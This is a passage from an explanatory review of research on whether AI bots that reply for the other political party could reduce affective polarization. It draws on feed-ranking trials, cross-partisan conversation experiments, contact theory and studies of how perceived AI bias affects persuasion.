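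Some of the people who declined the invitation explained why. One wrote that "any kind of discussion with the left is a total waste of time", and another said they already got enough "right wing garbage". Trials that rely on volunteers include few such people, but an unrequested AI reply would reach them.

### Five ranking systems on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran longer than these earlier trials and covered more platforms. Stray and colleagues held a competition for designs that might make feeds less divisive, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants kept the extension for at least a week, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of the five designs or to the platforms' normal ranking.

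Two of the systems only reordered existing posts and comments, and neither added any content from the other party. *Uprank Bridging* moved up those that a language model scored highly for qualities such as curiosity, respect and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material.

The other three put new posts into the feed:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut against expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democratic politician or a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. The new posts alternated between liberal and conservative ones.
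- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted stories on topics the user already read about, from 95 reliable outlets. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

None of the five interventions gave people a steady supply of the other party's arguments. With *Challenging Stereotypes*, about one post in ten would be an inserted post leaning toward the other side. With *Add News*, which limited inserted stories to 15% of the feed, fewer than one in 25 would come from an outlet on the other side.

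Across all five systems, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combined the thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Roughly half of the fall in the index came from warmer feelings toward the other party and half from cooler feelings toward the user's own. The systems had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party or on support for political violence.

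One and a half points equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Stray and colleagues also cite a review in which attempts to reduce polarization lowered it by 5.4 points on average. Most of those attempts were one-off treatments, whereas a ranking system can run indefinitely. The study's own estimate combines survey answers from just before the November election and from January, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded.

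Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They present these figures as averages across all five systems, but the figures probably describe only the two systems that reordered the feed without adding anything to it. In the supplement, the combined results for those two systems match the published averages to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. A simple average of the five systems' separate results would be −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13.

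The separate results are a better guide. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. "Actions" are likes, shares, comments and similar responses.

| System | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook, min/day | X, min/day | Reddit, min/day | Actions per day, all platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
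| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.64* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.55* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

The systems' effects on polarization are too close together to rank, because each estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD. The results suggest that a system can affect polarization without adding cross-party material. Of the two systems with a significant effect, one added news from across the spectrum, and the other only moved hostile posts down and constructive ones up.

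Engagement varied much more, especially on X, which participants used on their computers for about three minutes a day. *Challenging Stereotypes* raised that time by about 12% and the number of actions by nearly 40%. *Diverse Approval* cut time by about 17% and actions by about a quarter. Both replaced political posts with other political posts, so the difference probably comes from the kind of posts they added. Material that surprises people may hold their attention better than material chosen to suit everyone. That would fit the experiment by Saveski and colleagues, in which people spent extra time in opposing feeds.

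*Challenging Stereotypes* raised activity but lowered scores on the experience measure, which asked whether users had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike posts that contradict their preconceptions, or may miss the posts that the system removed. An AI reply could likewise lead Dana to write three angry comments and enjoy the site less.

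The published results do not break down users' actions by political side, so we can't tell whether any system led people to take part more in the other party's spaces. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing the phone feed as well might have larger effects. A platform-wide change could also alter what other people write, which an experiment on scattered volunteers would not detect.

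### What a reply adds to a feed

On this evidence, showing users modestly more cross-party material reduces hostility slightly at best and does not drive many of them away. A direct reply could have different effects for three reasons.

First, a reply is addressed to someone. Dana can scroll past a post about school choice without taking it in, but a reply to her own comment sends her a notification and concerns something she said, so it could affect her more than dozens of posts in her feed. It could also lead her to post more, as a reply from anybody usually does. A changed feed lacks this effect. The finding that time on Facebook did not change is therefore a poor guide to total engagement after an AI reply.

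A reply also contradicts Dana in public. Nobody else knows which posts she has read, so she can privately decide that a Republican has a point. She loses that privacy when the bot disputes her claim under her own comment, so feed experiments probably understate the risk that replies will backfire. They also miss some of the ways users shut out the other side. In the experiments in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, bot accounts followed users, and users tended to block the bots from the other party.

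A reply also puts some pressure on Dana to answer. If she says nothing, readers may think she has no answer. If she writes back, she has to work out what she thinks, which could commit her more firmly to her first position or make her notice a weakness in it. Nyhan and colleagues found that people were slightly less likely to comment on any given opposing post when their feed contained more of them. A direct reply is harder to ignore than a post in a feed, so it could draw some users into conversation and drive others off the thread.

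Conversation also gives people a chance to correct misunderstandings, which a feed mostly lacks. If Dana misreads a Republican's post, she will usually keep scrolling with the wrong idea, but someone talking to her can notice the mistake and explain. Many participants in the experiment by Saveski and colleagues said they would like to talk to the person whose feed they had seen, but the researchers did not arrange any conversations.

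## Experiments in which partisans talk to each other

In other experiments, researchers usually pay Democrats and Republicans to talk to a stranger from the other party and then survey them. These trials come closest to testing contact theory on political parties. Their immediate effects are mostly well above the 0.08 SD that Lowe found for contact in general, as the effects of online contact tend to be.

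### A perfect day or a party's flaws

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired strangers for video calls of about twelve minutes. In their first study, everyone discussed their idea of a perfect day. Every pair had one Democrat and one Republican, but the researchers told only some pairs this. People who knew their partner's party therefore had the same kind of conversation with the same kind of partner as those who didn't.

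Afterwards, those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than those who did not (*d* = 0.34). They felt no differently about their own party's voters. Three months later, the difference in warmth had disappeared.

A second study added two political topics. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversation again made people warmer (*d* = 0.41), but neither political topic had a significant effect. People who had to praise their own party felt that their partner had listened to them less.

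Criticism went better than praise. Pairs who discussed the other party's flaws talked for about 18 minutes, versus 13 or 14 for the rest, and were more likely to say afterwards that talking across party lines is important. In the recordings, many people agreed with a criticism of their own party. A bot reply to Dana that praised Republicans would resemble the least successful of these conversations. A reply that began by admitting something Republicans get wrong might work better, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

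In *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, Rossiter and Carlson (2022) chose a topic that should have made cross-party conversation go worse. Just after Joe Biden's inauguration, they had Democrats and Republicans chat online for eight minutes about the 2020 election, while a control group wrote short essays about it alone. They reminded everyone who had won and told the people in the chats which party their partner supported. Before the chats, 85% of the Republicans said they felt more like losers than winners in politics, so their situation was close to the threat described in social identity theory.

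Even so, the conversations raised warmth toward the other party by 6.2 degrees, and the Republicans did not benefit detectably less than the Democrats. Three days later the effect was 4.5 degrees, so only about a quarter of it had faded. The drop looks steeper in standard deviations (SDs), from 0.55 to 0.24, because the two effects were divided by different SDs. Lowe reports the same three-day effect as 0.36 SD, probably because he divided by yet another SD.

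The control groups may explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. Rossiter and Carlson compared a conversation with writing alone, so some of the 6.2-degree effect they found could come from the pleasure of having company. Santoro and Broockman compared conversations with other conversations. Other researchers have used the comparison that matters most for AI replies, a discussion with someone from the same side. *Does Having a Political Discussion Help or Hurt Intergroup Perceptions?*, by Bond, Shulman and Gilbert, reports an experiment with 238 people that found several signs of the group bias social identity theory predicts. But people who had discussed politics with an opponent still ended up with a better opinion of the other side than people who had discussed it with an ally. In *We Need to Talk*, Levendusky and Stecula (2021) also found that mixed groups reduced affective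 polarization more than same-party groups did, though their mixed groups read an article about how much the parties agree on.

The effect of a conversation also depends on how much the partners disagree. In a British experiment in 2022, 582 Labour and Conservative voters signed up for ten-minute chats about immigration or redistribution. Each could see the other's party and opinion. Sympathy for the other party's supporters rose by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, but the gain was about 0.3 points smaller for each point of difference between the partners' opinions on a five-point scale. In about a quarter of the chats, the partners only voiced opposing views. Sympathy didn't rise after those chats, but it didn't detectably fall either.

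Most of the British pairs avoided conflict. About half of the chats contained only agreement, and once Conservatives knew that their partner would see their opinions, they gave milder ones than they had a few days earlier. A bot built to dispute Dana's comment would produce the least promising kind of exchange.

### Showing, hiding or faking the partner's party

Because of the salience dilemma, it was unclear whether a visible party label helps or harms. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) built a phone app that could test this.

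Without mentioning politics, researchers invited Democrats and Republicans to try what looked like a new social media platform. The app matched each person with someone from the other party and asked them to discuss immigration or gun control by text. To earn payment, participants had to write 14 thoughtful replies over a week. The app showed some people their partner's real party, showed others no party, and falsely told the rest that their partner belonged to their own party. A control group wrote essays on the same topics. Days later, everyone answered political questions again in what appeared to be an unrelated survey about health, which made it harder to guess what the researchers wanted.

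Overall, the chats reduced polarization by 0.22 SD on an index of feelings and policy opinions. The table gives the reduction for each label, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Partner's party | Overall (SD) | Feelings about the parties (SD) | Policy opinions (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown correctly | 0.25* | 0.21* | 0.18 |
| Falsely shown as the user's own | 0.26* | 0.15 | 0.24* |
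| Not shown | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The chats without a label seem to have improved feelings least, but chance could easily explain the difference. The overall estimates for the correct label and no label differ by only 0.10 SD, and each has a margin of error of about 0.2. The experiment does show that a visible label need not spoil a political conversation, since people who knew they were talking to an opponent became less polarized.

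Santoro and Broockman's first study is clearer evidence that labels can help, because the label was the only thing they varied. Chatting about a perfect day made people warmer toward the other party when they knew their partner belonged to it. This supports Hewstone and Brown's advice to keep group membership visible during friendly contact. It also suggests that people could enjoy talking to a bot that hides its side without feeling any warmer toward Republicans.

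The effect of the false label is harder to explain. Combs and colleagues suggest that pressure from people's own side helps keep them polarized, in which case dissent from a supposed ally might relieve that pressure. A less encouraging possibility is that Dana, thinking a fellow Democrat is arguing against gun control, cools a little toward Democrats, which would also count as less polarization.

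### Hostile partisans and unpleasant conversations

If people with strong party loyalties are the most defensive, they should gain least from talking to an opponent. The best evidence comes from *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025), an experiment in Brazil. To include people who would normally avoid such conversations, Blattner and Rasocha recruited participants with social media ads that did not mention politics. They then offered them about twice the daily minimum wage for a half-hour video call about politics with someone from the other side. A control group watched a video about cooking or travel.

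The calls narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two sides by 0.4 SD, or more than a quarter. The effect was more than twice as large among people who had been more hostile than the median. These people had expected much worse conversations than they got, so they had more to revise, even though their conversations were no better than everyone else's and if anything they rated them slightly worse. People who talked to a hostile opponent improved at least as much as people who talked to a mild one.

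Part of the effect was still detectable three months later, unlike the effect of Santoro and Broockman's shorter calls. The Brazilian calls lasted at least 30 minutes, and more than 40% of the people assigned to one stayed for over an hour. Participants first read a profile of their partner, including what made that person happy or worried. They therefore met their partner as an individual as well as a political opponent, which may be why the visible disagreement did less damage than it might have on an anonymous thread.

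The American results are less certain but point in a similar direction. In the app experiment, polarization fell by 0.38 SD among Republicans and 0.09 SD among Democrats, though the difference between the parties could be due to chance. Republicans were also the group whose views hardened in the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, but that experiment showed them messages from opinion leaders, while the app introduced them to ordinary Democrats who answered them.

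None of these experiments shows the effect of a rude conversation, because no researcher assigned anyone to a rude partner. Combs and colleagues found that people whose partners wrote more politely became less polarized, particularly when the politeness came early. But politeness wasn't randomly assigned, and people who are open to the other side may lead their partners to be more polite. Wojcieszak and Warner (2020), in *Can Interparty Contact Reduce Affective Polarization?*, surveyed people about friendships across party lines and ran experiments on contact that people observed or imagined. Imagined contact is weak evidence of how people react when an opponent insults them.

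Outside party politics, Fiona Kate Barlow and colleagues reported in 2012 that negative contact predicts higher prejudice more strongly than positive contact predicts lower prejudice. That evidence is correlational, and prejudiced people may also have, or remember, more bad encounters. If the same pattern holds between parties, a bot that irritates one user in three could undo much of what it achieves with the other two.

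### Why people avoid these conversations

Contact can't help people who avoid it or cut it short. Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla used smartphone location data to study American Thanksgiving dinners in 2016. They found that dinners between people from Democratic and Republican precincts were 30 to 50 minutes shorter than dinners between people from precincts that favored the same party. In a 2017 study by Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl, most people on both sides of the debate over same-sex marriage gave up a chance to win money rather than hear from the other side.

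Blattner and Rasocha asked Brazilians what they would charge for a half-hour political conversation. The average participant wanted 45 reais (about $8.40) to talk with an opponent, twice as much as to talk with an ally. Expectations seem to account for much of the difference. In predictions that could earn them money, 63% expected a conversation with an opponent to end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for a conversation with an ally. The actual calls went much better than participants had predicted, especially in how respectful their partners were, which most participants cared about most.

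Americans make a similar mistake. In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts by video. Participants preferred partners from their own party because they expected opponents to be less pleasant and less informative. According to CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, they enjoyed both kinds of conversation equally. But they did learn less from opponents, who knew more that was new to them but were harder for them to learn from. Dana might therefore enjoy an exchange with a Republican and still dismiss the facts about school choice.

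Wang and Cohn (2025), in *Affective Polarization*, registered a trial that measures the same reluctance in dollars in the United States. Each participant names the lowest payment, from $0 to $10, that they would accept for a ten-minute anonymous chat with a Democrat, and the lowest for one with a Republican. A computer has already drawn a random offer. If the offer exceeds the participant's minimum, the chat goes ahead and the participant gets paid. Otherwise, there is no chat and no payment. Participants do best by naming their true minimum. If Dana would chat for $3 but says $5, she misses out on a $4 offer she would have accepted.

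*Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) reports that participants wanted about $1 more to talk to someone from the other party than to someone from their own. They also thought their own party's supporters were about 20% more capable and trustworthy, when tests had found no meaningful difference. Telling participants about the test results cut the price gap by roughly 30%, even though their feelings toward the parties hardly changed. The gap would also shrink if people charged more to talk to their own side, which makes this weaker evidence of new interest in opponents. Still, $1 is a small difference, so many Americans seem to see talking to the other party as a chore they would do for a small payment.

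### Wanting to talk again

The closest measure of out-party engagement in these experiments is willingness to have another conversation, which doesn't always change along with warmth. After the perfect-day calls, people liked the other party more but were no more open to discussing politics with its supporters. The British chats made people 1.2 points more willing, on an 11-point scale, to discuss politics across party lines. Two to three weeks later, they were still 0.5 points more willing, though the gain in sympathy had faded.

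The topic of conversation may explain the difference. Somebody who enjoys talking about beaches and breakfast with a Republican doesn't learn what it is like to argue with one. The British participants had talked about immigration or redistribution and found it bearable. Some wrote that they had expected an extremist or a quarrel and were relieved. If this is right, a friendly non-political reply would be the safer way to make Dana like Republicans, and a civil political one would be more likely to get her into their forums. The British follow-up calls for some caution because the control group had also had its chats by then, so the comparison relied on answers it had given weeks earlier.

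In Brazil, 81% of the people assigned to a call expressed at least some interest in meeting the same partner again. The calls also lowered the payment that avoidant participants wanted for a conversation with a new opponent, which is better evidence of willingness than a survey answer. Interest in talking politics with the other side outside the experiment rose too, by more than 40% among the people who had avoided it most.

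But participants also became more interested in talking politics with their own side, so the balance between the two did not change significantly. Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Reddit, where feedback increased engagement. A good conversation may simply make people want more political conversation. Because the control group only watched a video, we can't tell whether talking with an ally for half an hour would have had the same effect.

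### From a paid chat to an uninvited reply

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a stranger, and most would have lost money if they left early. In Santoro and Broockman's first study, 7,756 people completed the screening survey and 478 ended up in a conversation. Scheduling and technical problems explain some of the drop, but the people who remained were at least willing to video call a stranger. In Brazil, about a fifth of participants wanted more money than the researchers would pay, so the most reluctant people never had a call.

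The one real advantage of an uninvited reply is that it can reach such people, since the Brazilian results suggest that hostile and avoidant partisans may have the most to gain. But they probably changed their minds because they had a long conversation that went better than they had feared. A single comment disputing what Dana wrote gives her little chance to be pleasantly surprised. If she expects Republicans to pick fights, a Republican who contradicts her within a minute may seem to confirm it.

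The conversations were also private, so participants had no audience from their own party to impress. Combs and colleagues point out that in an open setting, members of one party may also gang up on the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a bot that moves the exchange into private messages than about one that argues in the thread.

These experiments are most useful for predicting what happens when a user chooses to answer and the exchange stays civil. In that case, hardening looks unlikely and some short-lived warmth looks probable, even when the party label is visible. The experiments are a poor guide to the average user, because most users may never have such an exchange. Suppose that 10% of the people who receive a bot's reply have a real conversation with it and become 9 degrees warmer toward the other party. If the other 90% become one degree colder after a stranger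 contradicts them in public, the average change is zero.

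## Whether an AI system can stand in for a member of the other party

Everyone in those experiments talked to a real supporter of the other party. When a bot answers Dana, she has no Republican to get to know, which matters more for contact theory than for social identity theory. Contact theory depends on her being able to like her partner and having a reason to connect that partner with other Republicans. Under social identity theory, a party label and an unflattering comparison may be enough to put her on the defensive, since Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group without meeting anyone from the other one. In the worst case, an AI reply would provoke her party loyalty as much as a human reply does, without giving her anyone to like.

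### Contact without a live partner

Psychologists have tested contact without a partner by asking people to imagine one. In a 2010 experiment by Husnu and Crisp, British non-Muslims spent a minute imagining a meeting with a Muslim stranger and another describing it. Afterwards they were much more interested in talking to Muslims than were people who had imagined a walk outdoors (*d* = 0.86). *A meta-analytic test of the imagined contact hypothesis* (Miles and Crisp, 2014) found a smaller average effect of 0.35 SD across the research up to then. The effect was larger on people's intentions than on their attitudes, which is encouraging for engagement with the other party.

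Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the 2010 experiment on a much larger scale, with 6,336 people in 36 samples, and found an effect of 0.13 SD. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in only four samples, but most samples had little more than a hundred people, so a real effect of this size would reach significance in only a few of them. Imagining contact probably makes people slightly more willing to meet the other group, though by far less than the original experiment suggested.

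Imagined contact may not work between parties. Wojcieszak and Warner had Democrats and Republicans imagine a pleasant chat in a restaurant with a stranger from the other party, or winning a cooking competition with one. Neither scenario directly reduced affective polarization.

Film and television give people a partner they can see but who cannot answer them. Banas, Bessarabova and Massey (2020), in *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice*, pooled 79 tests of such contact. Positive contact reduced prejudice (*r* = −0.23, or about 0.47 SD) and negative contact increased it (*r* = 0.31, or about 0.65 SD). The two effects did not differ significantly in size, so a disagreeable character can apparently increase prejudice at least as much as a likeable one reduces it.

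For American partisans, the best evidence comes from an experiment with a documentary about a workshop where Democrats and Republicans talked to each other. In *Content that's as good as contact?*, Ankori-Karlinsky, Blair and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to watch either this film or one about migrating wildebeest. About five days later, those assigned to the workshop film scored 0.14 SD lower on affective polarization. They were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to click a link to sign up for the organisers' newsletter, but no more likely to donate part of their payment to groups that do this kind of work.

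Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues argue that watching is less threatening than taking part, because people can watch in private and look away from anything they dislike. They also cite research suggesting that contact is more likely to backfire when people have not chosen it. Dana has neither privacy nor choice when an AI replies under her comment, but other Democrats reading the thread have both, so a courteous exchange between her and the bot might help them more than it helps her.

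Online contact at least gives people a partner who can answer. Imperato, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Allport meets internet*, combined 23 studies and found an average effect of 0.36 SD. The effect was 0.29 SD in experiments and 0.46 SD in surveys, which are open to self-selection. Most of the studies concerned religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and none dealt with political parties.

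*Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?* (Bianchi, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on contact without a human partner. Across 88 samples, digital contact was associated with 0.25 SD less prejudice on average. The effect was larger when people communicated with each other through computers than when they did something else, such as interacting with software-controlled game characters or taking on the body of someone from the other group. However, the studies compared differ in many ways, and game characters usually follow a script.

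Scripted characters may still do some good. Mulak, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, had judges assess 44 video games and found that people whose games offered better contact with minority characters were more accepting of minorities. This may be because tolerant people prefer those games.

### Whether people treat machines as social partners

A language model can respond to whatever Dana writes, which makes it a better conversation partner than a game character. But contact theory also requires her to respond to the model socially. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, argued that people automatically respond to computers this way. In a 1994 experiment by Nass and colleagues, people who had just been taught by a computer rated it more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings.

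Nass and colleagues also tested whether people would treat a computer as a teammate. In a 1996 experiment with 56 participants, they told some that their own results would depend partly on the computer's performance. These participants saw the computer as more similar to themselves, found its information friendlier and were more willing to follow it. Contact theory predicts much the same effects when people from different groups cooperate.

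In 2023, however, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with a desktop computer and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggested that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, early experiments with chatbots could overstate how socially people will respond to them after years of daily use. But a chatbot that remembers what Dana said about her son's school behaves much more like a person than a desktop computer does.

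People on X talk to an AI system but don't quite treat it as another person. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok, X's built-in AI, between March and October 2025. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, yet its posts received 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than people's posts in the same thread. Some of the gap in replies may arise because a factual answer ends the discussion. Grok also mostly posted when asked, whereas the Republican bot contradicts Dana uninvited.

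### The requirements one by one

The table applies the theories' requirements to a public reply that Dana did not ask for and to a private chat that she opens herself. The first four requirements come from contact theory. Typicality matters for generalization. The last two rows are conditions for hardening, so "met" in those rows counts against drawing Dana toward the other side.

| Requirement | Uninvited public reply | Private chat the user opens |
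|---|---|---|
| Equal status | Unmet | Depends on design |
| Common goals | Unmet | Depends on design |
| Support of authorities | Depends on design | Met, if the provider offers the chat openly |
| Friendship | Unmet | Depends on design |
| Typicality | Depends on design | Depends on design |
| Threat to the group | Met, if the reply disputes the party's merits | Depends on design |
| Loss of face | Met | Mostly unmet |

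**Equal status.** On X, people use Grok as a judge and a tool, not as an equal. A bot that corrects Dana with a source is also acting as a judge. In a private chat, the designers could have it play an ordinary voter who is sometimes unsure. There is little evidence on how much this would help. Imperato and colleagues could not test equal status because the participants in all their studies already appeared to be equals.

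A bot could ask Dana to help write a question for the school board that parents from both parties would want answered, instead of disputing her comment. In the experiments that Imperato and colleagues reviewed, contact had an effect of 0.35 SD when researchers told participants to cooperate and 0.15 SD otherwise, while common goals made no significant difference. They attribute this to timing, since a goal lies in the future, whereas people cooperate during the encounter itself. So working on something with Dana is probably more useful for an AI system than declaring that they both want good schools.

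**Support of authorities.** A platform's support for a labelled bot helps only if users respect the platform, and Dana may see its owner as a political opponent. Official support also made no detectable difference in the online experiments.

One reply is too short to build a friendship, but a chatbot could talk to Dana every evening. Friendships also grow when people tell each other about themselves, but an AI system has no daughter at a failing school. It must leave out such stories, borrow them from real Republicans and say so, or invent them. Inventing them would deceive anyone who did not know that the character was fictional.

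**Typicality.** Designers can give a bot the views of an average Republican, which no one can ensure with a stranger, but it is less clear that they should. Ciampaglia and Truong (2026), who studied the expectations people bring to political conversations, predicted that conversations reduce polarization most when the partner's position differs from what the party label suggests. A Republican who defends public schools would surprise Dana more than a typical one, but she could also more easily dismiss that Republican as an exception.

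The threat to the group comes from the message as well as the messenger. "Your party is failing poor children" attacks Democrats no matter who writes it. A bot gives Dana less to defend if it describes why some Republican parents want school choice and doesn't compare the parties.

Dana still has a human audience when she argues with a bot in a public thread, and conceding to a bot may embarrass her more than conceding to a person. Imperato and colleagues note that online anonymity can ease people's worry about how the other group will judge them, though it can also make them more hostile.

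An AI reply does not need to meet all of Allport's conditions. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* points out that they received relatively little support even in the meta-analysis that did most to establish contact theory. Wilder's experiment with the rival college suggests that typicality is harder to do without.

### Less threat, but less to generalize

Replacing the human with an AI probably weakens both the threat people feel and the generalization of goodwill to the other party, because a machine does not belong to the party it speaks for. Dana can concede a point to a bot more easily than to a Republican neighbour because she is not losing to a member of the rival party. She can also tell herself that the bot has access to more information than anyone and gains nothing by winning. But she can like the bot without liking any Republicans, whereas someone who treats a pleasant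 Republican as an exception still has to admit that one Republican is pleasant.

Information from the bot can still change Dana's view of Republicans. Suppose it tells her, accurately, that many Republican supporters of school choice have children in public schools. She has then learned a fact about real people, even though the bot isn't one of them. The workshop documentary may have worked partly this way, since it weakened viewers' negative stereotypes of the other party by 0.20 SD without making them think the parties agreed more on policy. But its viewers saw real Republicans speak for themselves, while Dana would have to trust the bot's description.

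Whether a bot does better or worse than a person therefore depends on the setting. In this invented example, a friendly private chat makes Dana 20 degrees warmer toward her partner, and a public argument makes her 5 degrees warmer. She extends 40% of that added warmth to Republicans in general if her partner is human and 10% if it is a bot. The last column is the change in her warmth toward Republicans.

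| Setting and partner | Warmth that spreads | Cost of threat | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly private chat, human | +8 | −1 | +7 |
| Friendly private chat, bot | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Public argument, human | +2 | −6 | −4 |
| Public argument, bot | +0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

The bot does better than a person only in the public argument, and only because it does less damage there. Real effects could differ, particularly if people like bots less than they like other people.

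The threat may also shrink less than the example assumes. Somebody set the bot up, and if Dana suspects a Republican campaign, she may see its reply as part of an organised effort to flood Democratic threads. One operator can send the same argument to thousands of Democrats, far more than a rude stranger could reply to in an evening.

### When people think the machine takes a side

Users' reactions therefore depend on whom they believe they are hearing from. In the transparency experiment described at the start, a plain AI label hardly changed how well a chatbot persuaded. Such a label may even help a little: *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple AI labels made people perceive less partisan bias. One explanation is the machine heuristic, people's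 tendency to assume that machines are objective and accurate. A label that reads "Republican AI" would undermine that assumption.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warning people about an AI system's political bias makes it less persuasive. ChatGPT held a three-round conversation with each of 2,144 Americans, trying to change an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that developers had trained ChatGPT on data skewed toward the other party's sources. A stronger version of the warning added a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Another group read that ChatGPT had biases that developers try to correct, with no mention of a side, and a control group saw a blank screen.

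In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% after the stronger warning. ChatGPT was also less persuasive after either partisan warning than after the message about bias in general, so it mattered whose side people thought ChatGPT was on.

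In the transcripts, people resisted after the stronger warning by writing more and arguing more, rather than losing interest or dismissing ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend conclusions that suit their party. Afterwards, these participants were also less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20). If the same happened on a platform, Dana would be more active while the bot was answering her but become less open to the next exchange.

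However, the warning did not have a detectably larger effect on strong partisans or on people who disliked the other party most. Social identity theory predicts that committed members will be the most defensive. Differences between subgroups are hard to detect, but this result does not support the theory.

The 28% figure could be too low for a counter-partisan AI reply. ChatGPT was defending economists' views, which do not belong neatly to either party, so nothing it wrote supported the warning, whereas every argument from a Republican bot would confirm its label. The figure could also be too high, because the warning implied that a supposedly neutral tool was secretly slanted, and people have less reason to feel tricked by a bot that openly declares its side.

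ChatGPT changed many minds even with the stronger warning. He and colleagues found even less resistance when an AI system from the other side checked facts. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot by restricting which news outlets each could search and instructing each to reflect one side's principles. In their first experiment, 412 people used both to check political headlines. People saw examples of each bot's outlets, and most could tell which way it leaned. Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when the bots correctly identified it as true, and fell by 0.78 points when they correctly identified it as false. For false headlines, it made no difference how far people thought the bot's politics were from their own.

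Political distance did matter when a bot confirmed a true headline that favoured the other side. People's trust in the headline rose less if they thought the bot was politically far from them than if they thought it was moderately distant. This case is the most like a counter-partisan AI reply, since the Republican bot would be telling Dana something true that helps Republicans. She might believe the same fact more readily from a moderate bot. Both chatbots had to consult independent fact-checkers where possible and were usually right, so we can infer little from these results about how people would respond to an AI system that argues for a party.

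In a second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 people choose their chatbot. Most liberals (89%) chose the left-leaning one, and most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one. Three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning one, so some people may have been choosing news outlets they trusted rather than a political side. Still, few liberals would have used the right-leaning chatbot unless someone assigned it to them.

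## Experiments with AI partners that argue or speak for the other side

Researchers usually get around this reluctance by assigning people an AI partner and paying them to talk to it. The results mostly support contact theory. People feel warmer toward the other party afterward, at least for a while, and there is little sign of backfire. But because the chats were private and the participants had agreed to take part, the results apply more directly to Dana opening a chatbot to hear from a Republican than to a bot answering her in a thread.

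### Avoiding a person and avoiding a bot

Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much unpleasantness people would accept to avoid the other party. They offered 608 Democrats and Republicans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration with the other side and writing about their own death. About half were offered a human partner and the rest a bot. A computer varied the length of the writing task until the two options seemed about equally bad. Participants had to do whatever they picked in the last round, which gave them a reason to choose honestly.

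On average, participants found three minutes with a human opponent as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with a bot as bad as 5.06 minutes. The team describes this as halving the aversion, but the medians were 3.38 minutes for a human and 3.00 for a bot, so the typical participant minded a person only slightly more than a bot.

An invented example shows how two groups can have the same median but different averages. Suppose five people would accept 1, 2, 3, 5 and 14 minutes of the writing task to avoid a bot, and another five would accept 1, 2, 3, 7 and 37 minutes to avoid a person. The median is 3 minutes in both groups, but the average is 5 minutes in the first and 10 in the second. In the real data too, a minority with a very strong aversion to human opponents accounts for most of the difference in averages.

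That minority matters because programmes that rely on human partners will struggle to reach it. In the Brazilian experiment, the people who most disliked the other side gained the most from talking to it. Some of the dread was probably misplaced here too, since in the conversations with real opponents, nobody insulted their partner or called them names.

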